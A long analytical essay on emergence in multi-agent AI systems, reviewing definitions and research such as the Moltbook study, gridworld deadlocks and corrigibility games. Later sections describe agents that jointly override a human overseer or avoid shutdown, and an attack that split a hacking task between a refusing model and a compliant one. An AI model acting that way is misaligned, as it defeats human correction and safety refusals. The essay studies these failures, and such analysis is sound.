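Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, offers a serious criticism of premise 2. Axelsson starts from much the same observation as Ferris. Surprise is subjective and may be gone the second time, and once somebody has described a phenomenon, others can anticipate it without having seen it. But Axelsson concludes nearly the opposite, that engineers should include the observer in the definition of emergence. The people involved choose how to divide a system into elements and levels, and different stakeholders divide it differently. How hard it is to deduce the behaviour also depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. Axelsson therefore prefers to ask *how* emergent a phenomenon is, on a continuous scale, and holds that emergence gets weaker as an organisation learns.

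The point about parts is correct, and premise 2 has to allow for it. The booksellers' loop is interaction-made if the parts are the two pricing programs. If the pair is treated as a single part of the book market, the loop is just something that part does. But once people agree on the parts, what they know or expect doesn't affect whether the loop is interaction-made. Eisen and a seller who had never heard of the loop could each hold one price fixed, and both would see the climb stop. Similarly, an object's speed depends on what it is measured against but not on what the person measuring it expects.

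Axelsson's scale measures how hard it is for a particular team to predict a particular system, which engineers need to know. Premise 3 calls this foreseeability. If we call it emergence as well, a team that learned to predict the bookseller loop would have to record that the emergence had weakened, although the two programs responded to each other exactly as before.

### Is the word empty?

If every product of interaction is emergent, the word may be too broad to be informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, makes this complaint in *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 essay in the collection Read the Sequences. He notes that the usual definition fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent doesn't explain it. He accepts saying that X "emerges from" Y if Y is a specific model with parts one can examine, but he objects to offering "emergence"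 itself as the explanation, because it makes people feel they have learned something without giving them any new predictions. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether the meaning changes.

DragonGod's forum post *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* compares "emergent" with "recursive". Learning that a sorting algorithm is recursive does not tell a programmer how to write it, but it narrows the search. Likewise, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain implies that single neurons are not conscious to any degree, which could turn out to be false.

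A commenter called gjm replied that this definition still catches dull cases. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons does, so weighing more than a kilogram would be as emergent as appreciating Mozart. Definitions that exclude such cases by demanding a different "kind" of property are vague in the way Yudkowsky complained about. Another commenter gave the example of a home-built computer, which may fail to run Windows because a better processor doesn't fit the socket. gjm agreed that this was worth knowing, but pointed out that it is more useful to know that running Windows depends on how the components interact than to know that they can't run it separately.

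gjm meant this as criticism, but it helps premise 1, which requires interaction as well as absence from the parts. The brain's weight fails the first condition, because neurons weigh what they weigh whether or not they signal to one another. The decimal-point bug fails both. So the word does exclude things, and the exclusion has practical consequences. An engineer who hears that a price rise is emergent in this sense knows that debugging either program by itself will turn up nothing wrong, and can check the claim by holding the rival's price still. Yudkowsky's deletion exercise gives a clear result here. "The $13,497 price was a behaviour of the two programs' interaction" is false, and "the $13,497 price was a behaviour" is true.

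The price rose because 0.9983 × 1.270589 is greater than 1. An engineer who only calls the rise "emergent" has not explained it, and Yudkowsky is right about that.

People also dispute whether anybody serious ever stopped there. In the comments on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later post that accuses Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man, one reader searched for "the power of emergence" and soon found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, calls emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". Other readers answered that Johnson was speaking loosely and that such a search will always turn up weak examples. The first reader also objected to every defence of the word, including the one above, on the grounds that giving an idea's name to a better idea doesn't answer criticism of the original. That seems fair, because Premise 1 shows that there is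 a sound way to use "emergent", but not that the next person to use the word will mean it that way.

### Does the word alarm people for nothing?

The pricing software went wrong because two people chose rules that worked badly together and neither set a maximum price. A customer who reads that a shop's software showed "emergent behaviour" may well imagine programs with plans of their own. Some engineers consider this a plain design error, and think that calling it "emergent" frightens the public or, worse, gives the designers an excuse.

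But an outcome can be both interaction-made and a mistake. The loop was both, and a simple price check would have caught it. Premise 1 doesn't imply that the outcome was mysterious or that nobody could have prevented it, and Ferris's second requirement is meant to keep such judgements out of the definition.

However emergence is defined, a reader who learns the word from published cases will associate it with surprise and trouble, even if most emergent behaviour is routine. Ferris notes that researchers who write a case study of emergence most likely know of the case because something unusual happened, and people called it emergence because they hadn't expected it. Researchers rarely write up interactions that go as planned. In a public incident report, it is probably better to leave the word out and say that each program set its price from the other's.

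### Was unpredictability the interesting part?

A philosopher may object that premise 1 keeps the word "emergent" but drops the idea that made it worth arguing about. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, notes that unpredictability was a tenet of classic emergentism. Lohse uses "weak emergence" more broadly than Bedau, for anything hard to predict only because people know too little or cannot compute enough, and finds this kind less interesting for the theory of knowledge because people who think societies reduce to individuals already accept that it exists.

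Lohse puts Schelling's model in the same category. If a real neighbourhood resembled the model in every relevant respect, researchers could run the simulation faster than the residents moved and forecast the segregation before it happened. Bedau acknowledged that some people would not call this a prediction. Lohse answers that by such a strict standard, most forecasts from agent-based models would not be predictions either, which would be an odd claim about a large part of science.

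That leaves behaviour that nobody could predict even in principle. Lohse examines three arguments that social systems show such behaviour and rejects all three as they stand.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that an organisation's response to an event such as a tax reform depends on internal structures formed by its earlier decisions, and that outsiders can never know these structures in enough detail to predict the response. Lohse replies that social scientists do make rough predictions about organisations, using observable behaviour and patterns that many organisations share, without access to anybody's mind. Baumann and Starnini did something similar with AI agents, forecasting the spread of posts from measured responses alone.

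Another argument is based on chaos. In November 1989 a spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference led to the opening of the Berlin Wall, which nobody could have forecast a month earlier. Lohse accepts that real chaos would defeat any human forecaster, since nobody can measure the starting state exactly. But a story of a small cause with a large effect does not establish chaos. To do that, researchers need a mathematical model that describes the system well and in which arbitrarily small differences lead to widely different outcomes, as well as long, clean records of the right variables. Such records hardly exist for societies, and even whether stock markets are chaotic is controversial.

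The last argument extends Broad's view of chemistry to society, so that groups would follow laws nobody could derive from facts about individuals. Broad's own example was weakened within a few years, as physicists and chemists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics. The social version is also harder to support. Broad's idea was persuasive because chemists in the 1920s knew a great deal about atoms and still couldn't derive the properties of compounds. Social scientists know much less about individuals, so they may fail to derive a group's behaviour only because they don't know the individuals well enough.

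Lohse allows that better evidence could revive the arguments from chaos and from Broad. For now, though, reserving "emergent" for what is unpredictable in principle has a serious drawback, because no well-supported example from social life would qualify.

The complaint is partly right. People who run groups of agents mostly worry about interactions they can't predict, and it is little comfort that the difficulty may be temporary. Axelsson makes this point about engineering projects, which have deadlines and budgets. If engineers can't finish the simulation in time, or can't find out the state of a very large number of elements, they have to treat the behaviour as though nobody could derive it, and study it at the level of the whole system. These are problems of foreseeability, and they are just as pressing if "emergent" means only "interaction-made".

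### Novelty that follows from the parts

Butterfield argues that a behaviour can be emergent even if it follows by strict logic from a theory of the parts, which is a stronger claim than step 4. He calls deducing one theory from another "reduction", and it usually needs definitions that link the two theories' vocabularies. Reduction seems to conflict with his requirement that emergent behaviour be novel, because the conclusion of a valid deduction contains nothing that wasn't already in its premises.

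Butterfield's solution uses limits. A physicist takes a quantity in the theory of the parts, such as the number of components, lets it grow towards infinity and deduces the behaviour in the limit. That behaviour can be novel compared with the behaviour at every finite value, even though the physicist deduced it.

The booksellers' formula gives a small illustration, if one ignores the rounding to whole cents. Let k be the product of the two sellers' factors, so that

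price after n rounds = starting price × kⁿ

For any fixed number of rounds n, the price rises smoothly with k. As n grows without limit, the price shrinks towards zero if k is below 1, stays at its starting value if k is exactly 1, and exceeds every bound if k is above 1. The sharp break at k = 1 appears only in this limit, but it still follows from the formula by school algebra.

Butterfield expects the objection that he chose his definitions to get the answer he wants. He replies that his definitions are close to those of many other authors, and that they are in tension with each other, so it takes some work to show that they fit together. The four-step argument can't use this defence so easily. Premise 1 doesn't mention prediction, so it is easy to conclude from it that prediction doesn't matter. Someone who rejects premise 1 has no reason to be persuaded.

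Such a person still has to accept the rest of the argument. Replacing "emergent" with "produced by interaction" turns premise 1 into a harmless definition and leaves the other steps unchanged, because premise 1 supplies only the name. Behaviour produced by interaction can be foreseeable, and a single agent can produce unforeseen behaviour, whatever we call either kind. Butterfield doubts that "emergence" has one best meaning, and he accepts Bedau's sense as a reasonable one alongside his own.

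### Did the agents do it at all?

People sometimes deny that a behaviour was emergent because they think humans were behind it, which has nothing to do with whether it was predicted. Moltbook, a forum open only to AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and announcing the end of humanity, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Some researchers largely assumed that the agents were acting independently. *Agents in the Wild* reports that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that the platform has no human users in the interaction loop.

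Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that humans drove most of what made the news. There was good reason to suspect this from the start, because security researchers had found Moltbook's database unprotected. They learned that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that anyone could post as any agent.

To tell agents and humans apart, Li used timing. Moltbook's agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent at regular intervals, for this site at least four hours apart, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A human can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore took the gaps between each account's posts and calculated their coefficient of variation,

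CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation of 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.3 and 7.4 hours have the same average but give 1.22. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Of the 9,838 active agents (those with at least five posts), Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The autonomous group contains 1,510 accounts, or 2.7% of all the agents in the data.

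Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted each one, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. This is weak evidence that autonomous accounts did not start the themes. Timing could classify only four of the six originators, and four accounts picked at random from the classified ones would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous account. Three of the four originators had irregular timing, but at least three of four random picks would also have irregular timing about 39% of the time.

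The 15.3% figure is also uncertain. A version of the study dated five days earlier gave 26.5%. That version accepted accounts with three posts, covered a shorter period and did not restrict the timing to posts. It also reported that irregular accounts more often belonged to Twitter profiles without followers and contained more promotional language, which seemed to confirm the method. In the later version, neither an account's content nor its ownership was significantly associated with its timing.

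Irregular timing doesn't necessarily mean a human was involved, either. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time has a CoV of √(1 − p), which stays below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. If it posts half the time, its CoV is 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group with no human involved. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for a shutdown of the site, has a CoV above 1.4 and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the long gap. Conversely, some of the "autonomous" accounts were probably running on a different schedule that a person had set. The typical one posted 11.3 times a day, whereas an agent that wakes at most once every four hours and posts once each time can't exceed six.

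Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. When the site came back, every agent needed a human to reconnect it. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li gives an autonomous share of 47.9% for the first few days after the restart and attributes it to autonomous agents resuming before the humans did. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. The 36.9% also fits the earlier version's classification, not the later one's 54.8%. Li acknowledges that there is no set of posts known to be human or autonomous to check any of this against.

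So the study gives good reason not to assume that Moltbook's agents acted on their own, but it gives a poor estimate of how many did. Better records could show how many did, though they could never settle premise 1. If OpenClaw had logged what triggered each post, nobody would need to infer the trigger from the gaps between posts.

Even a complete log would not show that the agents' *interaction* produced a behaviour. One of the six themes was talk of "my human", which Li traces to a suggestion in the site's instruction file that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Thousands of agents that read the same file will use the same phrase without reading each other's posts. On average, 91% of the viral material appeared in top-level posts rather than replies, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment in about 1% of cases. *Agents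 in the Wild* describes an emergent society but also calls the interaction "structurally hollow". Agents can influence each other by reading without replying, so these figures don't rule out interaction as a cause. Researchers could test for it by giving the same agents the same instructions, hiding their posts from one another, and checking whether behaviours such as founding a religion still appear.

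## Safe agents that make an unsafe system

Interaction between agents produces both the ants' foraging and the market crash, so knowing that a behaviour came from interaction is not enough to tell whether it is a problem. Safety researchers need a definition that compares what a system does with its specification, a statement of what an agent or system must do. They worry most about cases where every agent meets its specification but the system does not.

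Altmann and colleagues give a definition of this kind. Let F be a test that returns "true" if everything an agent or a system does satisfies the specification, and "false" otherwise. A system composed of the policies π₁ to π_N has an emergent property if

F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is the verdict of somebody who tests the agents one at a time and approves the system if they all pass. The left-hand side is the verdict from testing the system itself. Nobody's expectations enter into the formula.

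A system can also pass its test when one of its parts fails its own. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe groups of computer clocks that regularly exchange readings, calculate a common time from them and adjust to it. Such a group needs at least 3k + 1 clocks to tolerate k faulty ones, so four clocks can keep good time even if one is faulty.

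The formula also counts some cases that most people would not call emergent. Suppose ten agents may each spend $100, and the whole system may spend $500. If every agent spends its full $100, the system spends $1,000, although each agent stayed within its limit and none affected another. The total is a resultant, meaning that it is just the sum of what the agents spend. Altmann and colleagues say that emergent behaviour is not merely a sum, but their inequality doesn't exclude sums. The distinction hardly matters to whoever has to cover the overspending, but anyone who wants "emergent" to mean "produced by interaction" has to add that condition separately.

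### What gets lost when a specification is split

Altmann and colleagues trace the mismatch to the way people build multi-agent systems. They assume the designer has a correct specification, F*, for the whole system. The agents usually can't follow F* directly, because each sees only its own surroundings. The designer also can't easily work backwards from F*, because a simulation shows what a set of individual actions leads to, but not which actions will achieve a joint goal. The designer therefore writes a local specification for each agent, and a programmer or a training process turns each one into a policy.

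Both steps introduce errors. A trained policy often satisfies its local specification only most of the time, which is a familiar problem with single agents too. Even if every policy is perfect, the agents can satisfy all their local specifications and still violate F* if those specifications together are not equivalent to F*.

Suppose two agents have to pass through a doorway. Each can arrive at step 4 or step 6, and they collide only if they arrive together, so (4, 6) and (6, 4) are safe. A local specification can only restrict when one agent may arrive. If both agents' specifications allow both times, they also allow (4, 4) and (6, 6). If they give step 4 to the first agent and step 6 to the second, the agents never collide, but (6, 4) is forbidden even though it is safe. No pair of local specifications allows exactly the two safe combinations, because whether one agent's arrival time is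 safe depends on the other's.

When agents' policies are imperfect, their errors may also depend on one another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system whose joint error rate was 3.53 times the rate predicted by assuming independence and multiplying the agents' individual error rates.

The account fits the booksellers less well, because nobody had written an F* to split. Amazon might have wanted every book to have a price that somebody could conceivably pay, and the two programs don't match that specification if we apply it afterwards. But the failure happened because nobody had specified how the two programs should behave together.

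### The doorway and the trailing agent

Altmann and colleagues demonstrate the problem in two gridworlds, simulated floors on which agents move one square at a time. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. They used planning agents, which calculate a route that loses few points, and learning agents, which develop their policies by trial and error. They prepared each agent on its own, as if the two came from different vendors, and then put them on the same floor.

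One gridworld has two rooms joined by a single doorway. An agent starts in each room, with its target in the other. Both agents are equally far from the doorway and take the shortest route, so they arrive at the same moment and block each other. They stay there because neither has a reason under its policy to yield. The researchers stopped the run after 30 steps, when neither agent had reached its target.

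In the other gridworld, the agents share a set of coins. The example that Altmann and colleagues work through has five. The left-hand agent is equally far from the upper-left and lower-right coins, so its choice between them is effectively random. If it heads for the lower-right coin, the other agent gets there first because it is four steps closer. The left-hand agent then trails the other agent to each remaining coin and collects nothing. The pair takes 20 steps, the length of the other agent's route.

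Both failures are obvious to anyone who draws the two routes on one map. But testing either agent alone would miss them, because without the other agent there, each walks straight to its target. Even testing the two together could miss the deadlock, because if one agent started a couple of steps further back, they would meet on open floor, where there is room to pass.

The repairs use this fact. When two learning agents are equally far from their targets, the researchers give one of them an extra target to visit first, which adds two steps to its route and moves the meeting point away from the doorway. For planning agents, they give some squares higher weights than others, so that the two lowest-weight routes differ in length. To stop the trailing, a learning agent adds to its estimate of a coin's distance if the other agent is in the way. In the five-coin example, this adds four steps to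 the estimate for the lower-right coin, so the left-hand agent goes to the upper left and collects two coins while the other collects three. For planning agents, a weight that changes gradually across the map breaks the tie.

| | Before repair | Learning agents, repaired | Planning agents, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | deadlock, stopped at 30 steps | 13 steps on average | 16.8 steps on average |
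| Coins | one agent trails and collects nothing | at least 4 steps saved on average | at least 4 steps saved on average |

The savings in the bottom row come from 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins. In 15 of these layouts, both types of agent had shown the unwanted behaviour. The doorway results are less consistent than the averages suggest, since only six of the learning agents' first ten training runs converged.

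Each repair takes account of another agent on the floor, which the original local specifications left out. The designers had to know what would go wrong before they could choose a repair, and they fitted the changes in cost to particular maps. The repair for trailing can also fail if two routes to the same coin cross just before the coin, because the agent then detects its rival too late.

Whether each doorway agent meets its specification depends on which run is used to judge it. Each agent meets it in the single-agent baseline, when it has the floor to itself, but not in the joint run, where neither reaches its target. The booksellers' programs, by contrast, met their specifications throughout the climb. Somebody monitoring each agent separately during the joint run would notice the deadlock, because both agents stop scoring, but somebody monitoring the pricing programs in the same way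 would find nothing wrong with either.

### Were these failures unpredictable?

Altmann and colleagues say that they focus on the third of Fromm's types because it is not predictable, and that nobody can derive or expect an emergent property from the individual policies alone. This conflicts with their own examples. A person who knows the map, the starting squares and the rule "take the shortest route" can work out the deadlock on paper. The only real uncertainty is in the coin world, where a random choice decides whether the left-hand agent ends up trailing, but even there the kind of failure is foreseeable.

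Their claim is defensible if it stresses "alone", because two policies without a map do not determine whether the agents will meet. But then the behaviour is underivable only from an incomplete description, as in Hempel and Oppenheim's relative definition. The formula does not depend on this claim, and applies equally well to failures that are easy to predict.

Other writers on AI safety make a similar slip. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from interaction, reduces safety, reliability or accountability, and "cannot be observed in single-model evaluations". The last condition is reasonable if it means only that the failure doesn't occur during those evaluations. Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents* goes further, stating that examining the individual agents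 won't reveal whether a group will be brilliant, dysfunctional or dangerous. Sometimes it will, because an engineer who has watched both agents separately and knows that they will share a doorway can deduce a deadlock, even though nobody can observe one by watching a single agent.

### Expected or unexpected, good or bad

Kopetz and colleagues keep emergence and prediction apart more successfully. They write for engineers who connect independently run systems, such as industrial plants or cars on a road. In their definition, a phenomenon of the whole is emergent if it is of a new kind compared with what the parts do in isolation, whatever the observer knows. They therefore reject the surprise test of Ronald and colleagues. What people expect comes in afterwards, in a grid that sorts emergent behaviour by what an engineer should do about it:

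| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | the normal result of deliberate design | avoid it by following known design rules |
| Unexpected | a pleasant surprise | trace how information flows, monitor the running system, and learn enough to move the case into the row above |

The synchronised clocks belong in the top left. Kopetz and colleagues call for no action on behaviour in the bottom left, though an owner who comes to depend on a benefit that nobody understands won't know which software update might remove it. They concentrate on behaviour in the bottom right, which can cause a catastrophic accident in a safety-critical system.

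Their example of a case that has moved is deadlock in software. A seat reservation system might have two types of booking process. Type A locks the payment record and then the seat record, so that no other process can change them. Type B locks them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of the same type can run together without trouble. But if both types run at once, a Type A process may lock the payment record just as a Type B process locks the seat record, and each then waits for ever for the record that the other holds.

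This is the same problem as in the doorway example, with records in place of floor squares. Programmers could not explain such halts when they first met them. A full explanation followed around 1970, and computing students now learn several ways to deal with the problem. In this system, making every process lock the payment first would prevent the deadlock. Deadlock has therefore moved from the bottom right of the grid to the top right, although its mechanism has not changed and it is still emergent by Kopetz and colleagues' definition.

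They nonetheless call deadlock unpredictable "even in theory", because if two processes request the same lock at the same instant, nobody can say which one will get it first. That limits predictions about a particular run, but anyone who reads the two types of process can predict that a mixture of them *may* halt, which is all an engineer needs to know to prevent the deadlock.

### Capabilities and goals of a group

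In the cases so far, a group fails at something its members could do alone, but groups can also do things that their members can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for groups that come to resemble a single agent, with capabilities or goals that no member has. Its model case is a termite colony, where mound-building is an emergent capability because no termite can build a mound alone.

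Emergent goals need a different test, since people disagree about when anything has a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a system only if doing so helps predict what the system will do. For example, supposing that a termite colony wants a mound helps predict its behaviour, though supposing the same of a single termite helps little. Goals and capabilities are also independent, so a group might have a goal it can't achieve.

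For AI, they imagine three narrow programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Connected in a loop, the programs might design dangerous compounds far beyond what any one of them could design alone. Their example of an emergent goal is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only filters out unwanted posts or tries to keep users engaged, but together they might steadily shift the users' political views. The best way to predict the bots' combined effect might then be to treat them as one agent with a political aim, even though nobody gave any bot such an aim.

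Hammond and colleagues also write that emergent properties are, by definition, hard to predict from the individual components. But an emergent goal, in their sense, makes the group easier to predict, or there would be no reason to attribute the goal to it. Both statements can be true, because the first is about predicting from the components and the second about predicting from the group as a whole. A naturalist who has watched many termite colonies can predict that a colony will build a mound, even if they couldn't work that out from the behaviour of one termite.

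Hammond and colleagues exclude "mere accumulations" from emergence, but their example shows how hard that line is to draw. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker split a hacking job between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that accepts them. The capable model wrote difficult code that looked innocent, and the weaker one did the harmful part. Hammond and colleagues cite this as an accumulation, but the safety chapter of their report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, presents such combinations as the simplest example of a capability that no individual agent possesses. Under the specification-based definition, the behaviour is clearly emergent, because each model passes its own safety evaluation and the combination would fail.

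*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a deliberately small example that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. One agent has capability a and another has capability b. Reaching a forbidden capability c requires both, so neither agent can reach it alone, but they can if they pool their capabilities. The example works because c requires a combination. If every capability could be unlocked by a single other one, any capability the pair could reach would trace back to one that an agent already had. That agent could then reach it alone, so checking agents separately would be enough.

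The paper concludes that better component design cannot fix the problem. Removing capability a from the first agent does make this pair safe, but a designer who doesn't know which other agents will be present, or what they can do, can't tell that a is the capability to remove.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues called their discussion of emergent agency speculative. They knew of simple termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control, but they knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They were writing before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents that Anderson reviews.

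### Agents that would each accept being switched off

A corrigible agent is willing to let people correct it or shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for such agents in 2015. The agent should tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that each defer to a human overseer may not defer as a group.

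The starting point is an existing model of one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth u, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the agent has only an estimate. If the human never makes mistakes, the agent loses nothing by waiting, because the human will allow the action when u is positive and stop it when u is negative.

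A human who makes mistakes gives the agent a reason not to wait. In the model, the human approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) ÷ (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

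|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

The agent defers if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the human's judgement enough. With σ and β both equal to 1, it defers if its average estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The next case has two agents under the same human. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate, but each knows what the other believes. Each outcome is worth the same to both agents and the human, so their interests don't conflict. An agent is *individually corrigible* if it is willing to wait when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if two conditions hold. First, both agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every Nash equilibrium that doesn't involve random strategies, each agent must find waiting at least as good as its alternatives.

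In the paper's main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget 40/60, so the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is mildly optimistic about its own campaign, with an average estimate of 0.48, and equally pessimistic about the other's, at −0.48. Both σ and β are 1. The table gives what Agent 1 and then Agent 2 expects from each combination:

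| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 is off, Agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and the same holds with the agents reversed, so each is corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its expectation from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then prefers to act too, because it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Neither now wants to change, and the only equilibrium is for both to launch their campaigns and override the human, although each expects a worse result from this than from both waiting.

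The proof turns on what an agent's action adds when the other agent is acting anyway. Without Agent 1's campaign, the result is worth u₂. With it, the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, so the campaign adds

z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the single-agent rule still applies, with z in place of u. Agent 1's average estimate of z is 0.384. Its variance, which replaces σ² in the rule, is 0.32, so the agent would wait only if the average were at most 0.16. Because the average is well above that, the agent doesn't wait. Its own campaign would draw money away from one that it considers harmful, and if it waited, the human might mistakenly let the harmful one run alone.

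By the same rule, both agents acting is an equilibrium for any pair of opposite estimates between 0.3 and 0.5 in size. The example therefore does not depend on the estimates of 0.48 being close to the single-agent limit of 0.5.

Corrigibility does carry over if the joint result is u₁ + u₂. Agent 1 then adds u₁ whatever Agent 2 does, so it chooses as it would alone. This holds for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because slight departures from addition can break it. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 behaves as if the estimate were 0.55 and stops waiting for the human when the other agent acts. With a bonus of 0.05, it would still wait. Small departures are dangerous only for agents already near their limit, so a designer who keeps agents well inside it has some room for error.

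The result also depends on the human's mistakes. An agent that waits lets the human choose whether it acts or switches off, the same two options it had itself. If the human knows what each option is worth and always picks the best one, waiting is never the worse choice, whatever the agents believe about each other. Real overseers make mistakes and often know less than the agents do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when the human has limited information, even a single agent assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

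The definition counts a group as incorrigible if it has even one bad equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than the word suggests. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates this with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets 6, and this is the better of two equilibria. If both act, each side gets only 3, but this is also an equilibrium because a system that waited while the other acted would get 2. The group counts as incorrigible because both systems could end up acting. Communication might help them settle on waiting, though Agrawal and colleagues warn that it would also let them mislead each other.

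The test for individual corrigibility examines each agent with the other switched off, much as a trial of one pricing program keeps the rival's price fixed. To find the failure in the advertising example, a tester would have to check what each agent would do if the other had already decided to act.

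## Why behaviour gets harder to foresee in larger systems

The number of combinations of choices grows quickly as agents are added, but it is a poor guide to how hard a group is to predict. In the advertising example, each of the two agents can act, wait or switch off, so a tester can check all nine combinations. Ten agents with the same options have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion, which is too many for anyone to check.

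### Counting interactions

Each of n agents has n − 1 possible partners, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Three agents form 3 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 256 form 32,640. A system of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 4 for three agents, 1,013 for ten, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. The number of possible feedback loops grows even faster. Two agents that read each other can form one loop, as the booksellers' programs did. Three agents can form five, and ten can form 1,112,073.

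Many of these interactions may not matter, and most may never occur, because many agents have no contact with each other. If each of 256 agents reads only four others, there are 1,024 one-way links to examine out of a possible 65,280. Many agents are also alike. A hundred agents of three types have only six kinds of pair, just as the booksellers' two rules had only three pairings. The interactions between pairs also often explain everything a larger group does. For example, anyone who knows each pricing program's multiplier and which program it reads can predict how a ring of any length will behave.

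The number of possible combinations matters when a few are dangerous and nobody knows which. Suppose each pair of agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. A system of three agents then has a 0.3% chance of containing a dangerous pair, and a system of 100 has a 99.3% chance. Harm that requires three particular agents is even harder to find, for example when a forbidden capability requires three others, each held by a different agent. A tester who had cleared all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents would still have 161,700 groups of three to test.

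### A crowd with one changed member

A forecaster can know every agent in a group quite well and still be badly wrong about what the group will do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

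If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ only by 1 in one person's threshold, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

| Crowd of 100 | Average threshold | Rioters |
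|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but with the 1 changed to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The same, but with the 60 changed to 61 | 49.51 | 60 |
| Everyone has a threshold of 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is an example from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. On average these people are far keener to riot than the other three crowds, but nothing happens because nobody will go first. The average threshold tells a forecaster almost nothing here. What matters is the full distribution. If F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds no higher than x, and r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then

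r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close to the average, few people riot. As they spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Granovetter could find no sociological explanation for the jump, which comes from the shape of the curve.

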